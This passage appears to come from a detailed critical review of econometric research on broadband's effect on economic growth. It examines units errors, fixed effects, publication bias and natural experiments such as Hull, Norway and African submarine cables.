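Jahangard and Pourahmadi report that ten more subscriptions per 100 people raise growth in developing countries by only 0.014 to 0.019 per cent. This looks like a units error. Their coefficient is 0.0019 per subscription, for growth measured in logarithms, where 0.01 is about 1%. Ten more subscriptions therefore correspond to 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points of growth a year, and to 1.5 points in a smaller sample of 31 countries. With the units corrected, these estimates are at or above the top of the range for rich countries. However, average penetration was under one subscription per 100 people,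 so almost no country in the sample had experienced an increase of ten.

Their estimate of the income gap is harder to believe. In the 31 countries, GDP per head was 11.8% higher after broadband reached one subscription per 100 people. Even if penetration averaged four per 100 in the following years, each line would have added about three times GDP per head to the economy each year.

The likely reason is that the published equation has country effects but no year effects. All 31 countries crossed the threshold between 2004 and 2008, when income was rising anyway. In the paper's separate growth regression, growth unrelated to broadband or the controls is 3.8% a year. Without year effects, the "after broadband" variable picks up some of that general growth.

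### Four equations instead of an instrument

Röller and Waverman used a different method in their study of telephones in 21 OECD countries from 1970 to 1990. They wrote four equations, one for each link between telephones and the economy, and estimated them together. Koutroumpis applied the same structure to broadband in his 2018 report for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Each row of the table shows one equation's outcome and the variables that explain it in each model.

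| Equation | Röller and Waverman, telephones | Koutroumpis, broadband |
|---|---|---|
| Output: a country's GDP | Capital, labour, penetration, a time trend | Capital, labour, penetration |
| Demand: how many lines people want | Income per head, price | Income per head, price, education spending, research spending, urbanisation |
| Supply: investment in the network | Price, land area, government deficit, waiting list for lines | Price, how far one technology dominates the market |
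| Network growth: the yearly change in penetration | Investment, land area | Investment |

The output equation captures the effect of penetration on output, and the demand equation captures the reverse effect, since richer people want more lines. The other two equations describe how prices lead firms to invest and how investment becomes new lines. Estimating all four together separates the two effects only if some variables affect penetration but do not belong in the output equation. Those variables act as instruments, though they are not labeled that way in the model.

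For telephones, the main instruments are land area and the government deficit. Area never changes, so once each country has its own intercept in the output equation, area can't explain why GDP rose in one year and not in another. The deficit does change, but it widens in recessions, when tax receipts fall, so it depends on the outcome it is supposed to be independent of. Röller and Waverman were surprised to find that telephone investment was higher when deficits were larger. They suggested that this investment accompanied other government spending programmes, and those programmes could raise output on their own.

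### What changed the telephone estimate

Country fixed effects changed their results more than any other part of the method. Without fixed effects, 1% more telephone penetration was associated with 0.154% more GDP, and telephones accounted for 92% of OECD growth, which they considered unbelievable. Adding fixed effects reduced the 0.154% to 0.045% and the share of growth to about a third.

In a footnote, they re-estimated the output equation without the three other equations, and in both of those versions the estimate hardly changed. The full system made a clear difference only in a third version, which allows a different effect at each level of penetration. There it lowered the effect in countries with more than 40 lines per 100 people from 0.091 to 0.074. So most of the change in the estimates came from the fixed effects, and rather little came from the four equations.

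The claim that telephones produced a third of growth also depends on a questionable calculation. Röller and Waverman rescaled penetration so that it could rise without limit as a country neared 70 lines per 100 people. On that scale, Germany went from 0.29 to 2.10, an increase of 622%. They multiplied 622% by 0.045 to get 28% more GDP, or 1.24% a year over twenty years. That method is accurate only for small changes. In an equation that uses logarithms, a 7.2-fold increase multiplies GDP by 7.2^0.045, an increase of 9.3%, or about 0.45% a year.

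The same correction cuts the OECD average from 0.59 to 0.30 points a year, or about 15% of growth. It also removes some impossible results. In the published table, telephones add 2.70 points a year to French growth, although French income per head grew by only 2.27%. With the exact formula, they add 0.63.

### From telephones to broadband

Koutroumpis first applied the model to broadband in 2009. Minges reports that the study found gains of 0.26% to 0.85% of GDP for ten more subscriptions per 100 people. The range comes from estimating the same equation on the same data in four ways. Minges describes the sample as 15 EU countries in 2003–2006, while Jahangard and Pourahmadi describe it as 22 OECD countries in 2002–2007, so they may have used different versions of the paper.

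The model explained 98% to 99% of the variation in GDP, compared with 14% to 35% of the variation in growth in the study that used old networks. This difference doesn't show which study is more reliable. Large economies have more capital and more workers than small ones, so an equation for total GDP fits well whether or not broadband has any effect.

The 2018 report covers 35 OECD countries from 2002 to 2016, but Koutroumpis had complete data for only 241 of the 525 country-years. He used three-stage least squares with country and year fixed effects. This method first predicts the variables determined within the system using those determined outside it, then estimates each equation with the predictions, and finally re-estimates all the equations together to allow for shocks that affect several at once. The coefficient on broadband was 0.0464, with a standard error of 0.0201.

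The assumptions that separate cause from effect are hard to defend. Education and research spending appear in the demand equation but not in the output equation, so the model assumes that neither affects a country's GDP except by making people buy broadband. In the 2009 model, as Minges sets it out, education did appear in the output equation. The 2018 report also measures both types of spending as shares of GDP, so a rise in GDP, the outcome, directly lowers them by raising the denominator.

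The report also describes the inputs to its output equation as a country's capital stock and labour, but the data it lists are the share of GDP invested each year and the share of adults in the labour force. Neither share rises when a country's population grows, although GDP usually does. Some of that GDP growth may therefore have been attributed to broadband, which was spreading in the same years.

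Koutroumpis acknowledges some of the limits, writing that omitted variables can always exist and that the ideal test would compare two identical areas, one with broadband and one without. Other researchers have since found natural experiments that come closer to that comparison.

### Checking the 2018 arithmetic

To convert the coefficient into a gain in GDP, the report uses this formula:

gain = exp(0.0464 × (log of final penetration − log of initial penetration)) − 1

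The printed version has the exponential and the 1 the wrong way round, which would make every gain a loss, but the published results are positive. The exponential function reverses a natural logarithm, so natural logarithms normally belong in the formula. The published results appear only with base-10 logarithms:

| Change in lines per 100 people | Published gain | With base-10 logarithms | With natural logarithms |
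|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 1.40% | 1.41% | 3.3% |
| 20 to 30 | 0.82% | 0.82% | 1.9% |
| 3.8 to 31.3 (OECD, 2002–2016) | 4.34% | 4.34% | 10.3% |
| 3 to 38.6 (UK, 2002–2016) | 5.28% | 5.28% | 12.6% |

Koutroumpis does not explain this. If his regression used the same kind of logarithm for GDP and penetration, the formula is wrong and the correct gains are more than twice the published ones. But the published gains would be correct if the regression used natural logarithms for GDP and base-10 logarithms for penetration.

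Another result in the report suggests that at least some variables were base-10 logarithms. Koutroumpis found that the benefit of faster connections peaks at 9.8 megabits per second. If that regression uses the logarithm of speed, as his main speed equation does, the published coefficients put the peak at 9.7 with base-10 logarithms and 2.7 with natural ones. This doesn't show which type he used for GDP, so the doubt about the gains remains.

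The uncertainty in the coefficient is larger than the difference between the two readings. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.086. For the OECD over the whole period, that implies a total gain of 0.6% to 8% on the published reading, and 1.5% to 20% with natural logarithms.

### A one-off gain and a yearly one

The published gains also shrink with each additional ten lines, from 1.40% to 0.82%, because the model uses logarithms. These give every doubling of penetration the same effect, whether from 1 line to 2 or from 10 to 20. This is an assumption about broadband, and earlier work with the same model suggested the opposite. Röller and Waverman found larger effects once telephones were widespread, and Jahangard and Pourahmadi report that Koutroumpis's 2009 study found something similar for broadband, with a threshold at 30 subscriptions per 100 people.

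Koutroumpis estimated a level effect, whereas the World Bank study and Czernich and colleagues estimated growth effects. All three estimates for ten lines are around 1, and Koutroumpis wrote that his was "in line with previous findings", including theirs. The table shows the extra GDP from the same ten lines under each estimate, counting from when the lines are in place.

| Estimate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
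|---|---|---|---|
| Czernich and colleagues, 0.9 to 1.5 points a year | 0.9–1.5% | 4.6–7.7% | 9.4–16.1% |
| Koutroumpis, 20 to 30 lines, as published | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Koutroumpis, 20 to 30 lines, natural logarithms | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Czernich and colleagues had only about a decade of data, so they called their estimate a medium-term effect and described it as a lower bound on the potential long-run effect. It is a lower bound only if broadband keeps adding to growth after everybody has it. If the gains stop at saturation, as in Koutroumpis's model, the estimate overstates the long-run effect, and the error grows with each further year a government projects it.

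## How the results changed with countries, years and controls, and which results were published

The three best-known estimates all put the effect of ten more lines at around 1, which makes the evidence look more settled than it is. Other estimates, collected by Minges for the World Bank, range from just below zero in Senegal to 3.2 in Latin America. The table adds a result for rich countries from *Economic benefits of new broadband network coverage and service adoption* by Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2025).

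Each estimate is for ten more fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, unless the fifth column gives a different change. "Significant" means that if broadband had no effect, an estimate at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Sample | Years | Method | Estimate | What it measures | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 2003–2011, 17 quarters | One country over time | −0.03 | GDP growth | No |
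| Philippines | 2001–2010, 36 quarters | One country over time | 0.02 | % of GDP | No |
| United States, 48 states | 2003–2005 | Comparison of states | 0.16 | Private output outside farming | No |
| Germany, 424 districts | 2003–2006 | Comparison of districts | 0.26 | GDP growth, for a 10% rise in the *growth* of penetration | Yes |
| 15 EU countries | 2003–2006 | Demand, supply and GDP estimated together | 0.26–0.85 | % of GDP, probably for 10% more lines | Yes |
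| 32 OECD countries | 2002–2020 | Country and year fixed effects | 0.26–0.33 | % of GDP per head, for 10% more lines | Yes |
| Panama | 2000–2010, 40 quarters | One country over time | 0.45 | % of GDP | Yes |
| Developed countries | 2005–2009 | Country and year fixed effects | 0.77 | GDP per household, for ten more lines per 100 households | Only at the 10% level |
| 25 OECD countries | 1996–2007 | Prediction from older networks | 0.9–1.5 | Points of growth a year | Yes |
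| 120 countries | 1980–2006 | Comparison of countries | 1.21 (high-income), 1.38 (others) | Points of growth a year | Yes; others only at the 10% level |
| China, 31 provinces | 2004–2009 | Demand and GDP estimated together | 2.14 | % of GDP | Yes |
| 26 Latin American and Caribbean countries | 2003–2009 | Countries over several years | 3.19 | % of GDP per head | Not reported |

### Units and short series

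Some of the spread in the estimates comes from units. For the 15 EU countries, Minges prints the equation from Koutroumpis's 2009 study, which uses the logarithms of both GDP and penetration. The coefficient is therefore the percentage change in GDP when penetration rises by 1%, and ten times the coefficient is the gain from 10% more lines. Minges presents that figure as the gain from ten percentage points, the reverse of the Broadband Commission's mistake.

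Briglauer and colleagues also describe Koutroumpis's result as the effect of a 1% increase. If so, going from 10 lines to 20 would add 1.8% to 6.1% to GDP, about seven times the figures in the table. Their own estimate comes to 1.1% to 1.3% for a country that goes from 20 lines to 30, although it looks like one of the smallest.

The estimates for Senegal, the Philippines and Panama all come from Raul Katz and Koutroumpis, who studied each country separately. Minges uses a rule of thumb that a model with investment, labour and broadband needs about 50 observations, but these had 17, 36 and 40. He attributes the better result in Panama partly to its higher penetration, which was 7.0 lines per 100 people in 2010 against 1.8 in the Philippines. That may be right, but with so few observations the difference could also be due to chance.

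### Choosing the controls

The largest estimate in the table depends partly on how the researchers chose their controls. Antonio García Zaballos and Rubén López-Rivas started from 87 indicators that might affect GDP in Latin America and the Caribbean. They kept four that fitted the data well and did not correlate with one another: the spread between interest rates, the interest on new debt, debt to multilateral lenders, and foreign aid. There are about 2.2 million ways to pick four indicators from 87. Their final equation has no term for investment or the workforce, so the broadband estimate includes whatever those two contributed to GDP while broadband was spreading.

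The German estimate also depends on choices that the researchers could easily have made differently. Katz and three co-authors explained each district's economic growth from 2003 to 2006 by the growth of broadband penetration in 2002–03, population growth from 2000 to 2006 and income per head in 2000. Kenny asked why they used a single year of broadband, why its growth and not its level, and why income in 2000 when the period began in 2003. Katz and his co-authors ran no robustness tests, so it is unclear how much these choices affected the result. A researcher who tries several versions and keeps the one that looks sensible can end up with a statistically significant estimate without meaning to mislead.

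Robert Crandall, William Lehr and Robert Litan used another set of controls for the American states, including average temperature, union membership and business taxes. Their estimate for output was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Which countries gain most

In 2009 the consulting firm LECG estimated the effect of broadband in Europe and the United States, in a study directed by Leonard Waverman, who co-wrote the telephone and mobile phone studies. The Cypriot business newspaper Financial Mirror reported that ten more lines per 100 Americans would raise US GDP by more than $110 billion, or roughly 0.8%. LECG found significant gains in countries that already made medium or high use of information technology, but not where use was low. Kenny notes that the results were not robust and that broadband was associated with lower growth in poor countries. These were presumably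 the less well-connected European economies, since the study covered Europe and the United States.

This is the opposite of the World Bank's pattern, in which poorer countries gained slightly more. A firm without computers or trained staff has little use for a fast connection, which could explain why less connected countries would gain less in LECG's results. But it is hard to see how unused broadband would slow a whole economy, even if it wastes some money. More likely, some of the less connected countries were growing slowly for other reasons while they were adding lines.

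Changing the sample can reverse an estimate's sign within one study. *Economic impacts of mobile versus fixed broadband* (Thompson and Garbacz, 2011) found that mobile broadband raised GDP in its full sample of 43 countries, while the effect of fixed broadband was no different from zero. Low-income countries gained most from mobile. Minges reports that in the study's results for developed countries, ten more fixed lines per 100 households was associated with a gain of 0.77 in GDP per household, while ten more mobile subscriptions was associated with a loss of 0.52. The mobile loss was the more statistically significant result.

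Thompson and Garbacz suggested that people in rich countries may have used mobile broadband for unproductive purposes, or as a poor substitute for a fixed line. Minges doubted the result. Thompson and Garbacz had no household survey data, so they had divided national subscriptions by the number of households, and they had put fixed and mobile broadband into the same equation. When two technologies spread together, a regression can't easily separate their effects, and it often overstates one and understates the other. The coefficients of 0.77 and −0.52 look like an example of this.

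Other studies disagree about whether poorer or richer countries gain more from mobile networks. Edquist, Goodridge and colleagues (2018), in *How important are mobile broadband networks for the global economic development?*, estimated that 10% more mobile broadband adoption raises GDP by 0.8%, with a smaller effect in OECD countries. Controlling for capital, employment and education cut their sample from 135 countries to 90, and countries with missing data tend to be poor. An ITU analysis also concluded that poorer countries gain more. But *Mobile telecommunications and the impact on economic development* (2011), which covers ordinary mobile phones in 192 countries, estimates their contribution to yearly growth at 0.11% in low-income countries and 0.20% in high-income ones.

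### The crisis and the choice of years

In a chart by Minges, broadband penetration explained 98% of the quarterly variation in France's income per head between December 2000 and March 2008, but only 52% after that. Income rose during the expansion while households were signing up for broadband, and that alone was enough to produce a nearly perfect fit. Anything else that grew steadily in those years would have fitted French income about as well. The weaker fit after March 2008 presumably does not mean that broadband had stopped affecting income.

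Most of the published studies use data from before the crisis. For later data, Minges suggests leaving out the crisis years, adding a variable that marks them, or re-estimating GDP as if the crisis had not happened. The last option would replace the recession in the data with assumed growth. All three are defensible, but a researcher can choose among them after seeing the results.

Briglauer and colleagues show how much the choice of years and method matters within one dataset. They had 608 yearly observations, covering 32 OECD countries over 19 years. The table converts their coefficients into the extra GDP per head from ten more lines.

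| Version | Coefficient on fixed broadband adoption | Gain from 20 to 30 lines per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| All years, 2002–2020 | 0.026–0.033 | 1.1–1.3% |
| 2005–2020 | 0.053–0.055 | 2.2–2.3% |
| 2009–2020 | 0.085–0.102 | 3.5–4.2% |
| All years, with instruments for broadband | 0.173–0.195 | 7.3–8.2% |

They take the higher figures for later years as evidence that broadband matters more once many people use it. But the coefficient could also rise over time without any change in broadband's effect, since in a logarithmic model it measures the gain from 1% more lines. If every extra line added the same amount to GDP, that gain would grow with the number of lines, because 1% of 30 is more than 1% of 5. The model would then have the wrong shape, since Briglauer and colleagues chose logarithms because they expected diminishing returns.

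The highest figures come from using adoption in similar countries as an instrument. The researchers grouped countries by region and income in 2002, and predicted each country's adoption from the average of the others in its group. But similar economies often boom at the same time, and a shared boom would raise both the other countries' subscriptions and the country's own GDP. This version also had so many instruments that they had to replace the year fixed effects with a smooth trend. For the estimate of 0.173, the instruments were weak predictors of adoption.

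Briglauer and colleagues prefer the lowest estimates in the table and call them conservative. That seems the right choice, but most readers of a literature review will see only the preferred number. The highest estimate, from the same 32 countries, is more than six times as large.

### Networks built and networks used

They mainly asked whether countries gain from building networks or from people subscribing to them. They measured coverage as available fibre connections per household, and adoption as fixed broadband subscriptions of any kind per household. Doubling adoption went with 1.8% to 2.3% more GDP per head, while doubling fibre coverage went with a change of at most about 0.2% in either direction. In the average country in 2020, about 63% of available fibre connections had a subscriber.

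Briglauer and colleagues conclude that governments should spend more on persuading people to subscribe, for example with vouchers, and not only on laying cable. That follows if adoption causes growth. But adoption also responds more readily to income than coverage does. A household can sign up within weeks of getting a pay rise, whereas network operators plan their investments over many years, as the researchers note when arguing that coverage does not depend much on current GDP. If growth caused most of the correlation, adoption would have a large coefficient and coverage a small one, which is what they found. Adoption may still matter more, since an unused cable does little for anyone, but comparing the coefficients cannot show whether adoption causes growth or growth causes adoption.

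Their result for mobile broadband has a simpler problem. They report that 1% more adoption adds 0.084% to 0.113% to GDP per head, about three times the effect of fixed lines. But the variable counts all mobile phone subscriptions, including older phones that could do little more than call and text, so the estimate is for mobile phones in general. Since 2005, the average country in their data has had more subscriptions than people.

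### Past growth, speed and delay

A dynamic model includes the previous period's value of the outcome among the explanatory variables. This helps in studying growth because a country that did well last year will probably do well this year whether or not it added broadband. Mayer, Madden and Wu (2020), in *Broadband and economic growth*, used such a model and let the effects differ between income groups. Broadband penetration had no significant effect on growth. Faster connections were associated with higher growth, but the benefit was smaller where more people already had broadband. The researchers warned governments that the returns from ambitious targets are "neither immediate nor universally assured".

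Briglauer and colleagues also tried a dynamic model but rejected it as unreliable for their data. Last year's GDP per head explained this year's so well that even capital and labour no longer had a significant effect. Their decision was reasonable, because a model that finds no effect of investment on GDP is a poor test of the effect of broadband. The result also shows how little independent information 19 yearly GDP figures for a country contain. Most of the effect that a simpler model attributes to broadband comes from slow movements in both broadband and GDP, and many other things could have moved the same way.

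Studies also disagree about how soon broadband affects the economy. According to Minges, Czernich and her co-authors found that almost the whole effect appeared in the same year as the new lines. This is surprising for a general-purpose technology, but reverse causality would produce it. *The economic impact of mobile broadband speed*, which covers 116 countries from 2014 to 2019, reports no robust link between speed and labour productivity in the same year. After a one-year delay, 10% more speed was associated with 0.2% more productivity, but that result held up only in non-OECD and low-income countries. Delays of one, two or five years are all plausible, and the more of them a researcher can try, the less a significant result for one of them means.

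### Correcting for selective publication

Researchers, reviewers and editors tend to prefer statistically significant results that point in the expected direction. This is called publication selection, and it can make an effect look larger than it is even if every published calculation is correct. Economists can look for signs of it.

If broadband had no effect and only positive, significant estimates were published, a study with a standard error of 0.05 would need an estimate of about 0.10 to be significant, and one with a standard error of 0.20 would need about 0.40. The least precise studies would therefore report the largest effects. Without selection, estimates from imprecise studies would scatter more widely on both sides of the true value, but their average would be no higher than that of the precise ones.

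To measure this, economists run a regression on the studies themselves:

reported effect = α₀ + α₁ × standard error

The slope α₁ measures how much the reported effects rise with the standard error. The intercept α₀ is the predicted effect for a study with a standard error of zero, and serves as the corrected estimate. If three studies with standard errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 report effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the simple average is 0.23. The regression gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of zero, which is the true effect in this example.

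Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel (2015), in *Does ICT Generate Economic Growth?*, applied this method to information and communication technology. They searched for papers up to February 2014 and collected 415 estimates from 58 studies, including those by the World Bank and by Czernich and her co-authors. They dropped one study because some of its t-statistics were up to a hundred times larger than any other study's.

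The estimates were in many different units, so they converted each to a partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables move together once the controls are held constant. The formula is:

r = t ÷ √(t² + df)

Here t is the t-statistic, and df is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the equation. The World Bank's estimate for high-income countries has a t-statistic of 2.87. With 120 countries and eight coefficients, df is 112 and r is about 0.26. Squaring r gives the share of the remaining variation in growth that the technology explains, here about 7%. The method solves the problem of units, but a finance minister can no longer tell from the result how much GDP to expect.

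The results differ greatly by technology. The last column uses a second correction, which replaces the standard error in the regression with its square.

| Technology | Estimates (studies) | Slope α₁, with t-statistic | Corrected effect α₀ | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed telephones | 120 (33) | 0.86 (1.79) | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Mobile phones | 55 (14) | 1.42 (1.37) | 0.28 | 0.33 |
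| Computers | 48 (6) | −1.56 (−1.91) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Internet and broadband | 112 (15) | 3.27 (10.14) | −0.01 | 0.07 |

Across all technologies, the corrected effect was positive but small. Only the internet studies showed clear signs of selection, and their effect almost disappeared after the correction. Even at the higher estimate of 0.07, the internet explains about 0.5% of the variation in growth that the controls don't account for.

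Stanley and colleagues also found a stronger relationship between effect and standard error in papers that mention the technology in their title or abstract. This is consistent with selective reporting, because authors have less reason to care about the sign of a variable they included only as a control.

Selection alone probably can't explain a slope as steep as 3.27. If the true effect were zero, the typical reported estimate would have to be more than three standard errors above it. Chance produces a t-statistic above 3 only about once in 700 attempts, so researchers would have had to discard an implausible number of results. Some other bias must be larger in the less precise studies, possibly because of the type of data they use. A comparison of a hundred countries has fewer observations than a panel, so its standard error is larger, and unlike a panel it can't use country fixed effects.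 Less precise studies would then report larger effects even if every result were published. The large estimates deserve less weight under either explanation, but if the type of data is responsible, the cause is poor methods more than editors' preferences.

They also found that the half of the regressions that did not control for a country's starting income produced partial correlations about 0.12 higher, as large as the whole corrected effect of fixed telephones. Studies that tried to correct for endogeneity reported much the same effects as those that did not. Stanley and colleagues took this to mean that technology causes growth and not the reverse, but it is weak evidence for the same reason that the World Bank's Hausman test is.

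The main limitation is that the data are old. Across all 415 estimates, they centre on about 1995, before any country had broadband. The internet studies must use later data, but they mix dial-up with broadband and include little from the years when most people had a fast connection. Stanley and colleagues found that the internet had a significant positive effect in developing countries when they analysed it alone, but this was not robust once they allowed for other differences between studies.

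The version in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, by Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel (2018), covers 466 estimates from 59 studies and also finds "little evidence" that the internet has raised growth. Two of them then made a stronger claim for general readers in The Conversation's *The internet has done a lot but so far little for economic growth*, writing that it had done "next to nothing". That goes further than the statistics allow, because a small effect on yearly growth, or a one-off gain spread over a decade, would be very hard to detect in data like these.

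### Sponsors and repetition

Besides Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, other companies with an interest in networks paid for such studies. Nokia Siemens Networks commissioned LECG's study. Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, published a summary of its research under the title *Mobile broadband drives economic development*, although the summary describes the basic model as showing "a correlation rather than a causal effect".

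There is no good evidence that sponsors changed any of these results. The Broadband Commission and the ITU sponsored the studies of Panama and the Philippines, and in the Philippines the researchers reported no significant effect from fixed lines. LECG's report included the unfavourable finding for countries that used little technology. The record is worse on which results were publicised, where sponsors can have more influence.

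After its 2010 declaration, the Broadband Commission published a list of 100 reports on the economic effects of broadband and other information technology. It put nine of them in a table at the front under the title "Broadband's Impact on Economic Growth". Kenny read the nine:

| What Kenny found | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Does not discuss an effect on growth | 1 |
| Uses past evidence on information technology in general, with none on broadband | 2 |
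| Reuses the World Bank's 2009 coefficients | 3 |
| Relies on the regression for German districts, or a very similar one | 2 |
| Runs its own regressions, with results that are not robust (LECG) | 1 |

Six of the nine studies therefore rested on about three pieces of evidence, none of them strong. A reader who saw nine studies from banks, universities and consultants would reasonably have thought they confirmed one another.

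The Broadband Commission's fact sheet, with its range of 0.24% to 1.50%, has a similar flaw. One of its five figures is the World Bank's estimate. Another is an average of that estimate and five country studies from 2003 and 2004, when there was very little broadband to study. The lowest figure covers only Germany, and another covers only mobile broadband in India.

The confusion between per cent and percentage points has also lasted. *The Impact of Broadband Adoption on Economic Growth*, a journal article with data up to 2019, cites the World Bank for the claim that a 10 per cent increase in adoption raises growth in developing nations by 1.38 per cent. The article puts penetration in developing countries at 11.2 lines per 100 people in 2019, so the claim, taken literally, implies about nine times the effect found in the original regression.

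### What held up

Almost every study that Minges reviewed found that fixed broadband had a positive effect on growth, whatever the method or group of countries. If broadband had no effect and the studies had no bias, about half of the estimates would be negative. But reverse causality and publication selection would also push nearly every estimate above zero, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

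Agreement on size is more informative, and the studies that treat broadband as a one-off addition to GDP and use country and year fixed effects partly agree. For a country that goes from 20 lines per 100 people to 30, Koutroumpis's 2018 estimate implies a gain of 0.8% or 1.9%, depending on the type of logarithm, and the main estimate of Briglauer and colleagues implies 1.1% to 1.3%. The two studies are not independent, because they use many of the same countries and years, but both estimates are far below the total gain that the World Bank's coefficient implies over ten years.

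Several researchers also found that broadband has little effect until enough people have it. Minges notes that most studies suggest a threshold but disagree on where it lies. Koutroumpis put it at 30 fixed lines per 100 people in 2009, and the ITU found one at about 30 mobile broadband subscriptions. The usual explanation is that a network becomes more useful as more customers and suppliers join it. But the countries above the threshold are mostly rich, so the effect of any other advantage they have could look like a threshold in the data.

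If there is a threshold at 30 fixed lines, most developing countries were far below it when the Broadband Commission advised them to invest, and the world average is still only 20. These countries would have had to pay for most of a national network before seeing much of the growth the Commission had promised.

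## What studies within countries and firms found

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing places within one country. Towns in the same country share its laws, currency and recessions, and researchers can compare thousands of them, while the World Bank had 120 countries. Reverse causality can still be a problem, because phone companies build first where they expect demand to grow, so the first towns to get broadband were often about to do well anyway. A convincing study needs some places to have got broadband earlier for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

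In the English city of Hull, the council used to own the local telephone company, while BT served the surrounding area. The Hull company offered firms broadband about five years before BT did just outside the city. An old boundary between the two networks determined which company served a firm.

Researchers can therefore compare how much output changed at firms inside and outside the boundary, a method called difference-in-differences. If output rose by 6% inside and 5% outside, the estimated effect of broadband is 1 percentage point. Like fixed effects, this method removes permanent differences and shared shocks. It still assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without broadband, which is more plausible for two sides of a city boundary than for Denmark and Turkey.

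In Hull, early broadband had no effect on firms' output, productivity or sales growth, according to the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Broadband* (2015), a review for British policymakers. There was also no sign that firms moved into the city to get it.

A public programme in Norway extended broadband across the country in stages because its funding was limited. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used this rollout in a 2015 study of Norwegian firms. They found that broadband raised the productivity and wages of skilled workers and lowered those of unskilled workers, probably because a fast connection helps people who analyse information or solve problems and replaces some of the routine work that others do. An average over the whole workforce would hide most of this difference because the gains and losses partly cancel.

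### Sixteen studies out of a thousand

The What Works Centre searched more than 1,000 evaluations and reviews from rich countries for studies that could separate cause from correlation. It graded methods from 1 to 5 and required at least a 3, which means comparing changes in places that got broadband with changes in similar places that did not. A 4 means that something close to chance decided who got broadband, as in Hull and Norway, and a 5 means a randomised trial. The reviewers examined 111 studies in detail and rejected 93 for weak methods and two as irrelevant. Of the remaining 16, ten scored 3, six scored 4, and none scored 5.

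The review's main result is that 14 of the 16 studies found positive effects on the local economy. This is less impressive when the studies are sorted by what they measured. Some studies appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of firms | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Number of businesses, entry or exit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
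| Number of jobs | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of people in work | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wages or household income | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only 9 of these 23 results are clearly positive. A study could evidently count towards the other 14 if broadband improved one outcome and did not change the others. One of the 14, by Czernich and her co-authors, compares 25 OECD countries and is not a local study. The reviewers gave it a 4 for its use of old telephone and cable networks.

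The two mixed results on productivity, from the Norwegian study and a study of small Italian manufacturers, are more informative than the count. Among the Italian firms, broadband raised productivity only in those that also reorganised or adopted applications such as supply-chain software. In the rest, the effect was zero or negative. Firms that reorganise are probably already better managed, so some of the gain may not be due to broadband. But the pattern fits the slow payoff of earlier general-purpose technologies, and it would help explain why firms in Hull gained nothing from a head start in the early 2000s.

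### Submarine cables in Africa

Between 2009 and 2012, ten undersea cables reached the coasts of Africa and connected countries that had depended on older cables and satellites. The year a cable arrived depended more on engineering than on the local economy. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) compared people living within about 560 metres of a national fibre line with people living up to 11 kilometres away, before and after the cable landed. In three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, the share of people in work rose by 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points more near the lines. Less educated people gained too. This was the most encouraging evidence on broadband in poor countries, and the study's design was much stronger than that of anything the Broadband Commission had cited.

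Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of the results from the published files. This confirms the calculations but does not test the choices behind them. Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa Comment*, re-examined the survey locations and the definition of a connected place.

He found that the data are not precise enough to use a distance of 560 metres. To protect privacy, one survey programme shifts its recorded locations by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 kilometres in most of the countryside. The distance also has little to do with how Africans get online, since Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions in 2012 and only 2 million wired ones. In another survey, 52% of people in the supposedly connected zone had good 3G mobile coverage, compared with 69% in the comparison zone.

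Roodman corrected several errors, then widened the connected zone to 11 kilometres and compared it with places 11 to 22 kilometres away. In the survey where coverage had been higher outside the connected zone than inside it, coverage was now 75% inside and 33% outside. The table shows the estimated effect on the share of people in work, in percentage points.

| Survey | Original | After corrections | Wider zones, distance from fibre lines | Wider zones, distance from network nodes |
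|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys, eight countries | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Afrobarometer | 7.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| South African labour force survey | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The last two averages have standard errors larger than the estimates, so they are consistent with either no effect or a gain of one or two points. Most of what remains comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, where the rounds before and after the cable are almost nine years apart on average. Over a gap that long, the precise date of a cable's arrival hardly matters, and places near fibre routes may have pulled ahead for many other reasons.

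Hjort and Poulsen had also found that places near the lines became brighter at night, a common proxy for economic activity. But the satellites that measure this changed between 2009 and 2010, as the cables were arriving, and total recorded light worldwide jumped by more than half. Roodman concluded that the change of satellites caused most of the apparent effect on light.

His results do not show that fast internet had no effect on African employment. With the wider zones, he could not detect a larger rise in internet speeds near the network than further away. If both zones gained about equally from the cables, comparing them would show no effect on jobs even if broadband had created many.

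### Chinese cities, and instruments that raise the estimate

*Identifying the growth effect of internet penetration* (Cai and Wu, 2026) studied Chinese cities from 2005 to 2019. In a plain regression, ten percentage points more growth in broadband penetration was associated with 0.4 percentage points more growth in GDP per head. This is a level effect, because the regression relates growth in GDP per head to growth in penetration.

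Cai and Wu measure penetration per 100 households, and their wording could mean either ten more subscriptions per 100 households or 10% more subscriptions. The difference matters little. With about three people to a household, the first reading implies 1.2% more GDP per head for ten more subscriptions per 100 people. The second implies 1.7% more for a city that goes from 20 to 30 subscriptions per 100 people. Both are close to the one-off gains of 1% to 2% in the better cross-country panels.

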